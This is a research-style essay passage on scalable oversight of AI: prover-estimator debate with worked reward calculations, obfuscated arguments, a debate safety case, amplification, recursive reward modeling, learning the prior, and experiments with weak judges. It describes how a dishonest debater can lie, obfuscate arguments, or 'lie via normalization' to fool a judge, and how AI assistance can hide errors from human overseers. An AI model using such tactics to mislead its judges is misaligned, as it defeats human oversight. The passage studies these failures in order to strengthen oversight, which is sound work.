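Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, using a majority-vote construction that goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. They leave open whether most questions have such evidence, and whether a judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent. The judge's task is hard because thirty reports that all rely on the same survey look just like the stable example above, even though they are not independent.

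For mathematics and other exact work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to write machine-checkable proofs in Lean and reserving debate for less precise claims. This division seems right for inference too. A program can check a belief network's arithmetic even when a small error would change the result, and debaters can argue about whether the numbers in its tables are accurate. The division doesn't help when the network is so large that nobody can complete the exact calculation, which is the fragile part of the argument.

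## Debates in which the critic gives probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol, the critic uses whatever he knows to estimate how probable each subclaim is, whereas a critic who picks subclaims at random needs no knowledge of the subject. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the protocol in June 2025, and a July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main proof. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims as before. Bob, the estimator, only has to give probabilities that Alice can't show to be too high or too low, so he doesn't have to find a false subclaim.

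### One round

Suppose a claim counts as true if at least two of three lab reports support it, and in fact all three do. Alice says that the claim is true. Bob lies and gives it a probability of 0.2. The round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's 0.2 is too low, too high or about right. She says it is too low.
2. She splits the claim into three subclaims, one for each report.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
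4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities produces an answer for each report, and the majority rule turns the three answers into a result, 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". Because Alice said "too low", her reward is the result minus 0.2. Had she said "too high", it would be 0.2 minus the result, and "about right" would earn nothing. Bob always gets the negative of her reward.
5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round, where she argues about the probability Bob gave it.

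In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the random draw. A copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate gives the judge the evidence, so Alice can't tailor it to the path the debate took.

Later rewards count for more. Each one has ρ times the weight of the one before, where ρ is the limit on how fragile an argument may be. There is also a small reward at the start, which Alice gets if a random draw from Bob's opening probability matches her answer. With ρ = 2 and a single split, the weights are 1/4 for this opening reward, 1/2 for step 4 and 1 for the judge's check. Alice's average rewards then depend on what Bob does:

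| Bob's strategy | Opening | Step 4 | Judge's check | Total for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the claim and all reports a probability of 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gives the claim 0.2, then each report 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Gives the claim 0.2 and spreads the lie over the reports | 0.05 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

In the last row, Bob keeps his story consistent. He needs an 80% chance that at least two reports fail, and the least conspicuous way to get it is to give each report a 53% chance of failing. The judge then looks at one report and finds that it supports the claim, so Bob is off by 0.53. Mixing the two lies doesn't help him. If Bob lies about the claim, he loses at least 0.2 points, whatever he does afterwards.

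An honest Alice can therefore always say whether Bob's number is too high or too low and always pick the subclaim where he is furthest off. Bob must eventually tell the truth or face the judge, and either way Alice earns a reward large enough to outweigh her earlier losses.

### One hidden error among many parts

Brown-Cohen and Irving compare an obfuscated argument to a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer and even the programmer may not know where.

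Suppose the bridge, which is safe only if it meets ten conditions, fails exactly one, and neither debater knows which. Alice claims the bridge is safe. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to name the failed condition, and he would be right one time in ten. Here he instead gives "the bridge is safe" a probability of 0 and each condition a probability of 9/10 of being met, and adds that exactly one fails.

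Every draw from these probabilities contains one failed condition, so the result is always "unsafe". That agrees with Bob's 0, and Alice earns nothing in step 4. She then has to pick a condition and say in which direction 9/10 is wrong. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 when the bridge meets the condition and loses 0.9 when it doesn't. On average she gets

$$\tfrac{9}{10}\times 0.1 - \tfrac{1}{10}\times 0.9 = 0.$$

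Saying "too high" reverses the signs, and the average is again zero. With q parts, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being the false one, and the sum is still zero. If Alice splits the chosen condition into ten further parts, he answers 99/100 for each, and she is no better off. She could have earned the opening reward by agreeing with Bob that the bridge is unsafe.

Alice has to say in which direction Bob's probability for a condition is wrong, because it is always off by either 0.1 or 0.9. If she were rewarded just for Bob being wrong, she would benefit from every obfuscated argument.

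Bob can use the same numbers against a bridge that is safe. He again says 0 for the bridge and 9/10 for each condition. These probabilities are consistent, and when the judge checks a condition, Alice gains only 0.1. With ρ = 2 she would have gained 0.25 from an honest Bob, so Bob does better by lying. With ρ = 10 the weights become 1/100, 1/10 and 1, an honest Bob gives her 0.01, and lying leaves him 0.09 worse off. The weights can protect an honest argument only if they grow at least as fast as errors in the subclaims can multiply, but the reward for honesty is then very small.

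### Wrong in ways that Alice can't detect

In the bridge example, Alice knew nothing about where the error was. Usually she will know something, such as that old bolts fail more often than new ones, and Bob's probabilities have to take that into account. The proof requires only that Alice can't tell his probabilities from the truth, not that they are right.

Suppose Bob is given a long list of numbers, each the product of two large random primes, and must estimate the probability of the claim that each number's smaller factor ends in 3. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so he says 1/4 every time. Each claim is either true or false, so he is always off by 1/4 or 3/4. But as far as anyone knows, Alice would have to factor the numbers to identify the claims for which his probability is too low.

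The formal condition is called indistinguishability. A test f is any calculation that Alice could do with a question x, Bob's probabilities h(x) and a set of answers z to the subclaims, and that returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are δ-indistinguishable from the truth if every such test satisfies

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x, z_{\text{true}}, h(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x, z_{\text{drawn}}, h(x))\big]\right| < \delta.$$

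Here $z_{\text{true}}$ are the correct answers, $z_{\text{drawn}}$ are answers drawn from Bob's probabilities, and the averages are taken over all the questions that might come up. Alice's reward in a round is a calculation of this kind, so if no test exposes Bob, she can't earn more than about 2δ in any round by guessing his errors.

The proof builds such a Bob by repeated correction. He starts by treating all $2^q$ combinations of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice has a test that exposes him, he shifts his probabilities in the direction it indicates and adjusts them so that they still add up to 1. If the test was "old bolts fail more often", he gives claims about old bolts a lower probability. This is gradient descent, a standard method of improving a guess in small steps. A known bound on it implies that after on the order of $2^q/\delta^2$ corrections, no test exposes him. The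 finished Bob consists of Alice's own tests with a correction attached to each, so his size can be compared with hers.

Nobody can carry out this construction in practice, because checking whether a test exposes Bob requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, so training has to find him in some other way.

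### What the theorems guarantee

Let d be the number of times Alice splits a claim. The completeness theorem says that if an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she earns on average at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

against any Bob, however powerful. The soundness theorem says that for every Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average reward to at most

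$$\frac{\Pr(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where η is a tolerance that shrinks as Bob gets larger. With ρ = 2 and d = 4, an honest Alice earns at least 1/32, or about 0.031, per debate. An Alice who is right on 80% of questions can't earn more than 0.025 plus η.

Together these imply that when Alice leads, she answers all but a small share of questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy first, choosing it with the other player's best reply in mind. The protocol's designers recommend updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice, so that he is always close to his best reply.

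Li and colleagues, whose later protocol makes honesty the best strategy on every question, call this a much weaker condition. Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way, so he may have to relearn it whenever hers changes.

The guarantee for an honest Alice requires that she can answer every subclaim she raises and that her argument is stable. In the discussion under the June 2025 post, Irving explained why the first condition matters. One could rewrite almost any problem in the algebraic form that sum-check uses, where a single false answer changes nearly all the values. That would supply plenty of evidence and so make the argument stable, but Alice might be unable to calculate the values.

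Both conditions can fail on some questions, but the equilibrium theorem holds only if the share of such questions is far below the error rate it guarantees. This is because Alice can lose a full point in the last round on one bad question, as much as she gains on 32 good ones.

Soundness requires neither condition. Even if a dishonest Alice splits a claim in an arbitrarily fragile way, into subclaims nobody can answer, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from gaining on average.

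The result depends on Bob knowing what Alice knows. A reader asked what happens if she knows where the flaw is and he doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same set of heuristics, as when they are copies of one model, and that the result fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model. In the bridge example, if Alice knew which condition failed and Bob didn't, she could pick that condition, say that 9/10 was too high, and gain 0.9, even though she would be exposing the flaw in her own argument.

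### Is Bob's effort comparable to Alice's?

Brown-Cohen and Irving say that Bob can refute dishonest arguments on average with "comparable compute". The proof's upper bound on his size is on the order of

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

operations, where n is the length of the question in bits and each operation may call on one of Alice's own methods. The factor $2^{3q}$ arises because Bob keeps a probability for every combination of answers. For a single split into 30 reports, that factor alone is about $10^{27}$, so the splits have to be small.

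The tolerance η also has to be small compared with the honest reward, or a lying Alice could earn nearly as much as an honest one. With three subclaims per split, four splits, ρ = 2 and a tolerance of 10% of the honest reward, the bound is

$$3 \times 512 \times n \times 16 \times 102{,}400 \approx 2.5 \text{ billion} \times n,$$

leaving aside the constant factor. The whole tree has only 81 final claims. A judge could check them all.

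A bigger tree doesn't necessarily help. The honest reward shrinks by a factor of ρ with every split, so the bound grows as $\rho^{2d}$, while the number of final claims grows as $q^d$. The bound can fall below the number of final claims only if ρ² is less than q, which rules out ρ = 2 with three subclaims. With nine reports that all support a claim under majority rule, ρ is 1.8 and the bound does eventually fall below that number, but by the same rough calculation this takes 33 splits. The tree then has about $3 \times 10^{31}$ final claims, and an honest Alice earns two billionths of a point per debate.

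These figures come from an upper bound, and nobody has proved a matching lower bound, so the real requirement may be far lower. Against the simplest obfuscated argument, Bob needed only to divide 1 by q. Still, the theorem establishes something weaker than "comparable" suggests, because it shows only that Bob's effort grows polynomially with Alice's as long as the number of subclaims per split stays fixed.

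Finding a suitable strategy for Bob is a separate problem. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that it is unclear whether any polynomial-time algorithm can construct the debaters. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report that agents they trained under this protocol fell into degenerate strategies.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy can exist even when the debaters can't learn it. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's rule and have to infer it from verdicts. For some problems, opposing debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters make only a constant number of mistakes.

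Errors by the judge make learning even harder. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best deterministic learner makes ten mistakes with a flawless judge, but on the order of 1,000 if the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, 100 wrong labels would in the long run cause little more than 100 mistakes. The judge in these problems gives yes-or-no verdicts instead of scoring probabilities, so the results don't apply directly to prover-estimator debate. But they suggest that an equilibrium theorem for a known, reliable judge leaves out a large part of the difficulty.

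### The error in the first version

The 2025 definition of stability used conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the second report is sound given that the first is not. An argument was stable if changing every conditional probability by less than ε changed the probability of the conclusion by less than some fraction of ε, so errors had to shrink from subclaims to claim.

The old definition of stability misses errors that occur together, as the three lab reports show. All three support the claim, and if every conditional probability is within 0.1 of the truth, the conclusion is off by less than 0.03, so the argument is stable by that definition. But suppose Bob says there is a 6% chance that two of the reports fail together, with each pair equally likely. The claim then has a 6% chance of failing, which is higher than the 4% chance for each report.

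Some of Bob's conditional probabilities are now badly wrong, so the old definition sets no limit on how far off his conclusion may be. For example, he says that if the first report fails, the second has an even chance of failing too. Alice can seldom challenge that number, because the first report fails in only 4% of random draws.

The revision uses the overall probability of each subclaim, so that correlated errors count in full, and lets errors multiply by ρ at each split. Using overall probabilities also fixes a problem in the example about the divisors of 91. Bob's conditional probabilities had ended with a 0 for "9 does not divide 91", which made him look certain of the false claim that 9 divides 91. Alice now has to beat his overall probability that a given number does not divide 91, which is 7/8 for each of the eight numbers.

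### Barnes's objection and the reply

Barnes praised the paper's mathematics but doubted that the result should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She found the title, with its promise to avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it, but the 2026 revision kept it.

Barnes said that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post with Christiano. They had wanted a way for a judge to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also rejects those honest arguments.

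Barnes contrasted the theory behind the primality test with the argument that a large number has no factors because no range of candidates contains one. Either can depend on many steps. Mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly see whether a proposed lemma about primes is false, but nobody can see which range contains a factor. A protocol that checks only stability treats the two arguments alike. Barnes also mentioned Christiano's example of unsupervised translation. A model that learned a language without any translated texts may translate a sentence correctly but be unable to give a compact, stable argument for its translation.

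Irving agreed with her. He wanted more experiments with human participants and datasets designed to provoke obfuscation, because he thought the experiments since 2018 had been too weak to detect it. Barnes asked for well-trained judges who engage deeply. She also wanted a high standard of success, requiring a protocol to lead to the correct answer very reliably rather than just beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

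Jacob Pfau, another participant, pressed Barnes on the point. He suggested that many people who knew about obfuscated arguments might not have realized that they threaten only completeness, and that the result should be significant news to those people. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem.

She seems to be right about the theory. A judge who rejects every long argument is already safe, so the new protocol improves on that only by accepting some long arguments, and it is guaranteed to reward only the stable ones. The size of the improvement depends on how common stable arguments are. Pfau proposed testing this with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about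 what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

### Stability in the debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The 2025 sketch by UK AISI concerns an AI research agent in a datacentre with no outside connection, which does in 12 hours what would take people one or two weeks. The argument has four main claims:

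- Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium.
- Close to equilibrium, the agent is wrong on only a small share of questions.
- That share doesn't grow during use, because training continues.
- Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

An average guarantee suits this setting because a single wrong answer does little damage. It would be much less reassuring if one error could be catastrophic.

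Stability matters for the sketch's second claim. The sketch compares debate with an imaginary computation that expands every argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human about each final point. Since training only gets close to equilibrium, the agent's answers would match a slightly disturbed version of that computation. The case therefore needs a reason to believe that small disturbances leave the answers correct, but the team had none and left the box for evidence blank.

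This part of the case has other gaps. Prover-estimator debate doesn't penalize Alice for using a word in different senses in different subclaims, because the judge sees only the last subclaim. A debater in the physics experiments did this with "the iceberg". The judges may also be biased. A reader of the protocol post asked about people who always find gloomy claims improbable, and Irving acknowledged that such a bias could make the full computation unsafe even without errors from debate. UK AISI says that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

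### What the judge learns about a disputed posterior

Suppose the systems reporting 0.71 and 0.58 use this protocol to debate the claim that the posterior is above their midpoint, 0.645. The first system plays Alice and outputs "true". The second plays Bob and gives the claim a probability of 0.3.

The score in a single debate depends partly on random draws, so an honest Alice can finish below zero. Her average score over many debates is more informative, but it is small. With ρ = 2 and four splits, if the score for one debate has a standard deviation of 0.5, the judge needs about 25,000 debates to measure the average to within 0.006, which is the difference in average score between an Alice who is always right and one who is right 80% of the time.

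Repeating the debate on the same network removes only the randomness in the draws. Bob's probabilities match the truth on average over many networks, but on this one they may happen to be wrong in the direction that a dishonest Alice names. She would then earn more than an honest Alice, however often they repeated the debate.

The guarantee for honest debaters may not cover the dispute. For a formula with 300 coins, the natural subclaims are counts that neither system can calculate, and improbable evidence makes ρ very large. A system that correctly defends a probability of 0.71 might earn nothing. The guarantee's conditions are easier to meet when the systems disagree about an entry in the network's tables and can argue about several independent studies.

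If training did produce a Bob like the one in the proof, his opening probability would be useful. Close to 30% of the networks for which he said 0.3 would have a posterior above the midpoint, since otherwise Alice could show by a simple count that his probabilities were off. The judge would know how often claims of this kind are true, but would still have only a probability of 0.3 that the claim is true of the network in dispute.

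## Amplification and recursive reward modeling

In amplification and recursive reward modeling, the judge relies on assistants that training has made accurate on smaller questions. There is no opponent to point out mistakes, as there is in debate.

### Amplification as an algorithm

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) represents amplification with the operator Amp(M), which stands for a human answering a question with access to a model M. Each round of training makes M imitate Amp(M).

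Christiano and colleagues ran four processes side by side:

1. The human takes a question, asks the current model several subquestions, and combines the subanswers into an answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the human picks subquestions and combines subanswers.
3. This imitator takes the human's place and, with the current model, answers many more questions.
4. The current model learns to give those answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

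At first the model answers at random, so only questions the human can answer alone get good answers. Once the model has learned to answer those, the human can use it to answer questions that split directly into them, and the model learns to answer these too. Each round adds only one layer of splitting, so nobody has to build the whole tree of subquestions.

If every round worked perfectly, the final model would answer like a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on. This idealized limit is called "Humans Consulting HCH" (HCH). If each person asks three subquestions and the tree extends ten levels below the top person, it contains 88,573 people. The trained model is supposed to give the top person's answer in one step.

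Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on five small computational problems, with a hand-written program in place of the human. Amplification learned to solve all five almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, though it took about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Because a program decomposed the questions, the experiment gives no evidence that people can decompose realistic ones.

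### Amplification on a posterior

One of the five tasks is close to computing a posterior. The model receives a function of six yes-or-no variables and must sum its values over every combination that matches a pattern, such as "the first is 0, the fourth is 1, and the rest can be anything". The program fills in the first open variable with 0, then with 1, and adds the two results.

The same method counts the throws that satisfy F. For the three coins, splitting on x, then y, then z makes a tree of 15 questions. A second tree, with y fixed as heads, gives the other count needed to compute the posterior. With six variables a tree has at most 127 questions, but with 300 coins it has about $4 \times 10^{90}$.

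Many of these questions may be repeats. Suppose F has 100 brackets of the form "a or b or c" and no two brackets share a coin. Even if a branch ends as soon as its outcome is certain, splitting bracket by bracket produces more than $3^{100}$ branches, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. But once a bracket is satisfied, the remaining question is the same whichever coin satisfied it, so the tree contains only 300 different questions, apart from ones with obvious answers.

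Bacchus, Dalmao and Pitassi (2014), in *Solving #SAT and Bayesian Inference with Backtracking Search*, turned this observation into an algorithm that stores every subanswer and looks it up when the question recurs. It also breaks a formula into separate parts whenever they stop sharing variables. With a suitable order of splitting, its running time is

$$n^{O(1)}\,2^{O(w)},$$

where n is the number of variables and w is a width that differs from treewidth by at most about a factor of two. The cost is therefore exponential in the width but only polynomial in the number of variables, which matches the standard exact algorithms for belief networks. For the 300 days of rain, the algorithm asks about the remaining days given today's weather, which makes roughly 600 different questions.

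Christiano and colleagues compare amplification to dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and saves the result, except that a neural network replaces the lookup table. On a graphical model of low treewidth, amplification could therefore learn to reproduce a known exact algorithm, as long as the human splits the problem in a good order and the training questions include the subquestions that come up.

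At a treewidth of 100 there may be more than $10^{30}$ different subquestions, and training can cover almost none of them, so the model has to guess from patterns in the questions it has seen. Christiano and colleagues anticipated that the trained model may use heuristics that have nothing in common with the human's decomposition. They count this as an advantage because splitting a problem into independent pieces is often inefficient. But a model that answered all such questions correctly in polynomial time would be the fast general method that the hardness theorems make so unlikely, so the trained model must sometimes be wrong on hard networks.

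People can also choose better decompositions than splitting on one variable at a time. Bacchus and colleagues mention formulas stating that pigeons can each have their own hole when there are fewer holes than pigeons. Any tree that splits on single variables is exponentially large for these formulas, but a person who recognizes the pattern can say immediately that the count is zero. Amplification can use such insights when the human has them.

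### How small errors add up

How fast errors grow depends on how the human combines the answers. Suppose an exact count is right only if both of its parts are right, and the model also makes a fresh mistake on 1% of questions, independently of its other mistakes:

| Levels of splitting | Answers in the tree | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 97% |
| 3 | 15 | 86% |
| 6 | 127 | 28% |
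| 10 | 2,047 | about one in a billion |

To have a 90% chance of answering correctly after ten levels, the model could get only about one question in 19,000 wrong. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this buildup of errors. Their model was always slightly less accurate than the human-and-model team it imitated, and that team was slightly less accurate than the model had been one level down.

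Estimates tolerate small errors better. If two counts are both 1% too high, so is their sum. The model introduces its own error at each level, so relative errors multiply once per level instead of once per answer. Over 300 levels, overestimating by 1% at each level still makes the count about 20 times too large, and overestimating by 0.1% makes it 35% too large. If the errors had random directions, most of them would cancel out.

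A steady bias of 0.1% would be very hard to notice. Suppose the model overstates a count by 0.1% for every coin that is still open, but only when y is heads. At every split, its answer then differs from the sum of its two subanswers by just 0.1%, which would ordinarily count as excellent imitation. But the model would report a posterior of 0.80 when the true value is 0.75. The human would not catch this by splitting on z instead of x and comparing the totals, because the bias depends only on how many coins are open, so the totals would agree. Only the single throws at the bottom of the tree are free of the bias, and there are too many of them to add up.

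### Decompositions with questions the model can't answer

Amplification has its own version of the obfuscated arguments that defeat debaters. In a comment under the post by Barnes and Christiano, Barnes describes it as a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. People can't always tell the resulting tree of questions, which gives a wrong answer, from a good tree that gives a right one "without unpacking the entire tree". The comment is only two sentences long, but the problem could plausibly arise in training.

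Suppose a human wants to know whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, has any factors apart from 1 and itself. The human splits the range of possible factors in half, and copies of the model keep splitting the ranges they are given. Nearly every narrow range contains no factor, so the model learns to answer "no" for narrow ranges. Each pair of "no" answers combines into a "no" for a wider range, and after about a thousand rounds the model's answer is that the number is prime. The tree of answers would look the same if the number really were prime, and in both cases nearly every answer a person could check would be correct.

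The same thing can happen with improbable evidence. If only one throw in $2^{40}$ satisfies F, the count in a random small group of throws is almost always zero. A model trained on such groups learns to output zero, so the total is also zero, even though a formula with 300 coins would have $2^{260}$ satisfying throws.

The human can cause the problem here just by choosing a natural way to split the question, even though no opponent is trying to mislead them. It could get worse if the model also chooses the subquestions, a task Christiano and colleagues expect people to delegate once the model is good enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat obfuscation as a weakness of many recursive methods, not just of debate.

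It would help if the model could answer "I don't know." In the 2018 experiments, the hand-written program returned a question mark when subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, and the model learned to do the same. But in the RSA-2048 example, the "no" answers are consistent. To answer "I don't know" there, the model would have to detect that it couldn't find a factor even if one existed.

### Recursive reward modeling

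Recursive reward modeling applies a similar idea to evaluation, with each trained agent helping the user judge the next. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, and the user can use ordinary reward modeling to train an assistant for it.

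The user has to divide the evaluation to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the plot makes sense, the new agent gets no reward for a sensible plot and may sacrifice it for something that is rewarded. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions. They leave open whether an assistant's mistakes lead to bigger mistakes in the next agent, or whether training can be set up to dampen them.

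They also compare the method to logical formulas. With one agent, the question is whether there is a behavior x that the user approves of, which resembles an NP problem. With an assistant, it becomes whether there is a behavior x that the user still approves of whatever the assistant points out. Each further agent adds another such layer and moves the problem one level up the polynomial hierarchy. No fixed number of agents would be enough to compute posteriors in general unless the hierarchy collapses, because counting is at least as hard as every problem in it.

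### Is evaluating easier than doing?

Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They cite the widely held belief that P differs from NP as support. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief implies that some of those problems are hard to solve, but not that hard tasks usually have results that are easy to check.

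Checking exact counts is coNP-hard. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "no" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is "Does every throw fail to satisfy F?", because a single satisfying throw proves that the answer is no. This problem is as hard as any in coNP, and it is the same as checking the claim that exactly zero throws satisfy F.

Counts can be checked in polynomial time if and only if they can be computed in polynomial time. A polynomial-time check would imply that P equals NP. Finding a number that passes the check is an NP problem, so it could then be solved in polynomial time too.

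Even rough estimates of a posterior are hard to compute. Given any formula G, we can add a new coin y and define F to be true in two cases: when y is heads and the other coins satisfy G, or when every coin lands tails. If no throw satisfies G, the posterior probability that y is heads given F is 0. If at least one does, it is at least 1/2. Anyone who could quickly check the claim "the posterior is below 0.4" on every network could therefore tell whether G can be satisfied.

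The assumption can hold again when a system supports its number with something that may take a long search to find but is easy to check. This could be a satisfying throw or, on a network of low treewidth, the groups of variables used in an exact calculation. In the dispute between 0.71 and 0.58, the user should therefore reward a system for giving support that can be checked, and an assistant could help check it. If the network is hard and neither system can give such support, the assistant faces the original problem.

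### Critiques and assisted evaluation

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging gets easier at each level of critique. Their 32 participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, wrote critiques comparing two people's answers, and then critiqued those critiques. On 64 school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques, with about 15 minutes spent at each stage. A majority vote among five independent answers, which takes about as much total effort as a critique of critiques, reached only 82%. A third level of critique raised accuracy to 94%, a gain of only two questions.

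The results were less clear when people judged AI output. On harder mathematics questions, participants scored 44% alone and 69% after reading two answers from Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model that scored 63% by itself. This is good evidence that people can evaluate work they couldn't have produced. Reading the model's critiques of its own answers raised their score to 70%, and another level of critiques lowered it to 66%. These changes amount to one and three questions out of 64, so they may be noise. The AI systems were also much weaker at higher-level critique than at answering.

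An overall score can also hide what happens when the AI system is wrong, which is when a judge is most needed. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI oversight. One form of help resembles amplification with the roles partly reversed: a Gemini model splits the task into subtasks and fills in the answers it is confident about, then the person edits those and answers the rest.

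This help raised the accuracy of three-person panels only from 62.5% to 64.5%. On questions that Gemini got wrong without human help, the panels' accuracy fell from 36% to 22%. Another form of help, in which a Claude Sonnet model offered up to three possible answers with reasons, caused a similar drop. On one dataset, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own.

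The comparison between assisted and unassisted panels was observational, so other differences between them may explain part of the drop. The drop is still a bad sign for recursive reward modeling, where the assistant and the agent under evaluation may be copies of one model. If both output 0.58 because they miss the same part of the network, the assistant will make the user less likely to notice the error.

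A more modest form of the assumption may be enough for some purposes. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes that a weak supervisor can be useful without solving or judging the whole task. A weaker critic comments on a stronger model's work, and the stronger model then learns to do as well without the comments as it did with them. This method improved performance on reasoning and alignment benchmarks. Such a critic might suggest a different starting point for a sampler without knowing anything about the posterior. That could improve both disputed estimates, but it wouldn't show the judge which was more accurate.

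### Learning the prior

Barnes and Christiano hypothesize that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by generalizing from data. Debate and amplification suit the first kind. For knowledge that comes from data, Christiano proposed learning the prior, also called imitative generalization, in 2020. Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

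Her example is a set of labeled dog photos in which every husky stands on snow. A model could learn that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves, or that a photo with many white pixels at the bottom shows a husky. Both rules fit the photos equally well, but only the first works for a husky on grass. A person would find the first rule far more plausible, and the method uses that judgment.

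The machine searches for a set of background notes, Z, and people make two kinds of judgment about it. They say how plausible the notes are in themselves, and how likely each label y is for a photo x if the notes are true. Models learn to imitate both judgments, so that people don't have to make billions of them. The machine then looks for the notes with the highest total score:

$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, Z).$$

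Finally, people use the best notes to label new photos, and a model learns to imitate their labeling. People never have to study the whole dataset, and the way the system generalizes to new cases comes from human judgment.

This could catch an error that checking a calculation can't, such as treating the bent coin as fair. Suppose people give the note "y lands heads one time in five" a prior probability of only 1 in 1,000, and otherwise assume that y is fair. In 100 tosses, y lands heads 20 times. The assumption that y is fair scores about −69.3 and the note scores about −57.0, so the machine chooses the note despite its low prior.

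Choosing the best notes is easy with only two candidates, but searching a larger set is much like searching for the most probable explanation of some observations, which is NP-hard in general. Applying the notes can be hard too. If they describe a network with 300 coins, the probability of y given the notes and the evidence is the same posterior that the systems were arguing about. In the full proposal, people would use amplification or debate to work with long notes, so the limits of those methods apply here as well.

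Even scoring the notes for plausibility is difficult. Irving explains why in *learning the smooth prior*, which Evan Hubinger published. Suppose four slightly different ways of saying that a husky looks like a wolf, plus the statement that tomatoes are usually red, each have a probability of 0.9. The four husky statements are almost certainly true or false together, so the probability that all five are true is about 0.81, but multiplying the five probabilities would give 0.59. To score a long set of notes, people would have to know how thousands of statements depend on one another.

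Rohin Shah suggested that debaters could keep splitting the notes in half until they disagreed about a single sentence. But they would then need the probability of that sentence given all the others, which a person can't judge directly. As Shah understood Irving's objection, that probability depends on a sum over exponentially many combinations of statements, much like the count of satisfying throws. Irving hoped that probabilities for small groups of statements might be enough to reconstruct the whole, but he didn't know how to state that assumption precisely.

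Irving also described a way to cheat called "lie via normalization". Suppose 1,000 forecasts are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. A system could give each forecast a probability of 1% whenever asked about it. The total would be 1,000%, but a judge who saw only five forecasts at a time would notice nothing wrong. Hubinger suggests letting debaters cite what their opponent would have said in a different debate. At 1% per forecast, a debater would have to cite more than 100 such answers to prove the contradiction.

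## What experiments with weak judges have found

The theorems assume debaters who play well and a judge who is right about small claims. Experiments test whether language models come close enough to this for debate to work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that debate worked in 2023 with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, it helped judges who couldn't see information that the debaters had, but results were mixed when the judge could see everything. Most 2026 experiments study the second situation, where the judge sees the whole problem but is worse than the debaters at solving it. This is closer to a dispute about a belief network that everyone can read.

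### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a problem and then act as a critic of its own solution, free to agree or disagree with it. After some rebuttals, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the solver defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles that require inferring a rule from colored grids. Their June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added competition mathematics.

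The first three columns of numbers below are macro-F1 scores. The F1 score for "correct" is twice the number of correct solutions the judge accepted, divided by the sum of the number of solutions it accepted and the number that were correct. Macro-F1 averages this with the corresponding score for "incorrect". A judge that accepted everything when 61% of solutions were correct would be 61% accurate but have a macro-F1 of 0.38.

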